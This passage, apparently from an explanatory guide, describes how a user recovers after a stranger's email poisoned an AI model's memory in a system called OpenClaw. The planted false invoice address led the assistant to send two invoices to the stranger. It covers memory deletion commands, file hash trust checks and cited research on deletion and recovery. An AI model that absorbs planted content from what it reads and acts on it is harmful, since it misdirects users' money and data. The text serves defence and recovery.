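She should also save the correct address before running `memory forget`, because that command also edits the software's stored copies of MEMORY.md. The nightly run replaced the correct address with the false one, but the copy stored before that rewrite still contains the correct one. That copy is in a database rather than an ordinary file, so a separate backup of the folder would be easier to use.

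She then runs `memory forget` with `--dry-run` on the session about the email, which lists what the command would delete. Running it again without `--dry-run` deletes those entries without a confirmation prompt. The command can remove too much because it works on whole sessions. If she also agreed a deadline in that conversation, the command deletes an entry about the deadline too. It also deletes any merged entry to which the session contributed.

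The command can also remove too little. The assistant sent the invoices in separate sessions, which Hanne has to select as well. If consolidation took the address from one of the assistant's own notes, the entry may have no recorded session. The command also misses untracked paraphrases. Hanne has to delete such lines by hand. She should also remove the email, or the assistant may reread it and save the address again.

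Editing MEMORY.md by hand, even to repair it, can leave the assistant without its standing memory. OpenClaw keeps a hash of the file, a kind of fingerprint, from the last write it tracked. A change made in a text editor doesn't update the hash. The next time the assistant writes to the file, OpenClaw detects the mismatch, marks the whole file as untrusted and no longer loads it automatically. The command `openclaw doctor` reports when this has happened.

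Next, Hanne tells the assistant to remember the correct address, which the attack had displaced. She doesn't restore the whole earlier file because that would undo two weeks of good entries. A correction also leaves more to rebuild from than a deletion does. Zhao and colleagues tested a method that withdraws everything based on a bad item and then rebuilds what it can. In one set of tasks, it rebuilt 45.1% of the eligible items after a correction and 22.4% after a deletion. In another, it rebuilt 33.1% and 5.1%. The method prevented any further use of the bad information, but only because the researchers gave it a complete record of which items came from which.

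Hanne repeats the dry run and checks the current candidates with `openclaw memory promote`. The false address should not appear in either output. Even if these commands find no more matches, a reworded copy could remain.

Finally, she opens a new session and asks where her next invoice should go. The right answer is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that the false address is gone. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the earlier two, tested deletion with 456 secrets designed so that a reader could also work them out from other messages. In a system that stored every message, the researchers deleted the message that stated the secret and ten more that seemed related. The assistant then gave the secret away in only 8% to 11% of cases. But when the researchers gave the same model all the relevant messages that remained, it worked out the secret in 41% to 46%.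 Unlike these secrets, a stranger's lie has no other messages that reveal it at first, but each invoice the assistant sends to the false address adds a record from which the address could be recovered.

When Hanne asks whether the assistant has forgotten the address, she should also avoid typing it out, because that would put it in her own words into a new transcript, which the nightly run may read. She should repeat the question a few days after turning dreaming back on. She also has to resend the two invoices and consider what the stranger could do with the originals.

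### Keeping evidence or erasing it

Hanne could trace the false address only because the transcript still existed. Old records also preserve details that summaries lose. But if she wanted to remove a client's medical details, keeping the transcript would be a problem. `memory forget` doesn't delete transcripts, and even deleting a session in OpenClaw ordinarily leaves an archived copy.

Other designs favour the historical record even more. *Kumiho*, a system described in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), never overwrites an old version of a memory and only changes the label that shows which version is active. This is very useful for an investigation, but it also preserves secrets that someone wants deleted. The same is true of systems in which unused memories fade, because the right search can still find a faded record, as *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out. Search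 indexes can also retain deleted information unintentionally. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) demonstrates that text can be reconstructed from entries that an index has marked as deleted but still holds.

According to OpenClaw, its audit log records who did what, in what order and with what outcome, but it contains no message text, and queries cover only the past 30 days. The log might help Hanne establish when something happened, but she couldn't find the false address in it.

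Ameur and colleagues built software that can erase a message and everything derived from it. It encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model had in view when it wrote that memory. Destroying a message's key makes the message and every memory derived from it unreadable, including copies in old backups. In their tests, none of the 71 secrets could be recovered afterward. The record of which memory came from which stays readable, so an investigator could still see how far a message had spread, though not what it said.

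The cost is that many harmless memories become unreadable too. If a memory depends on *f* messages and the user forgets a random share *p* of all messages, the chance that the memory survives is about

**(1 − p)^f**

If each message has a 1% chance of being forgotten, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 180 has a 16% chance. In the experiment, forgetting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions and could see earlier summaries, but 3.8% when it summarised four messages at a time. Rewriting the lost summaries from the surviving messages restored the quality of the assistant's answers, but this is possible only if those messages have been kept.

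It makes sense to investigate a planted memory before deleting it. Hanne can move the email and the transcript somewhere the assistant can't read, and erase them once she has sorted out the invoices. If a password has leaked, she should change it immediately and delete every copy she can find before she investigates. Companies may not be free to choose when to delete. OpenClaw's developers built `memory forget` partly for requests under the GDPR, the European data protection law, but their plan also mentions a future "legal hold" that would block such deletions.
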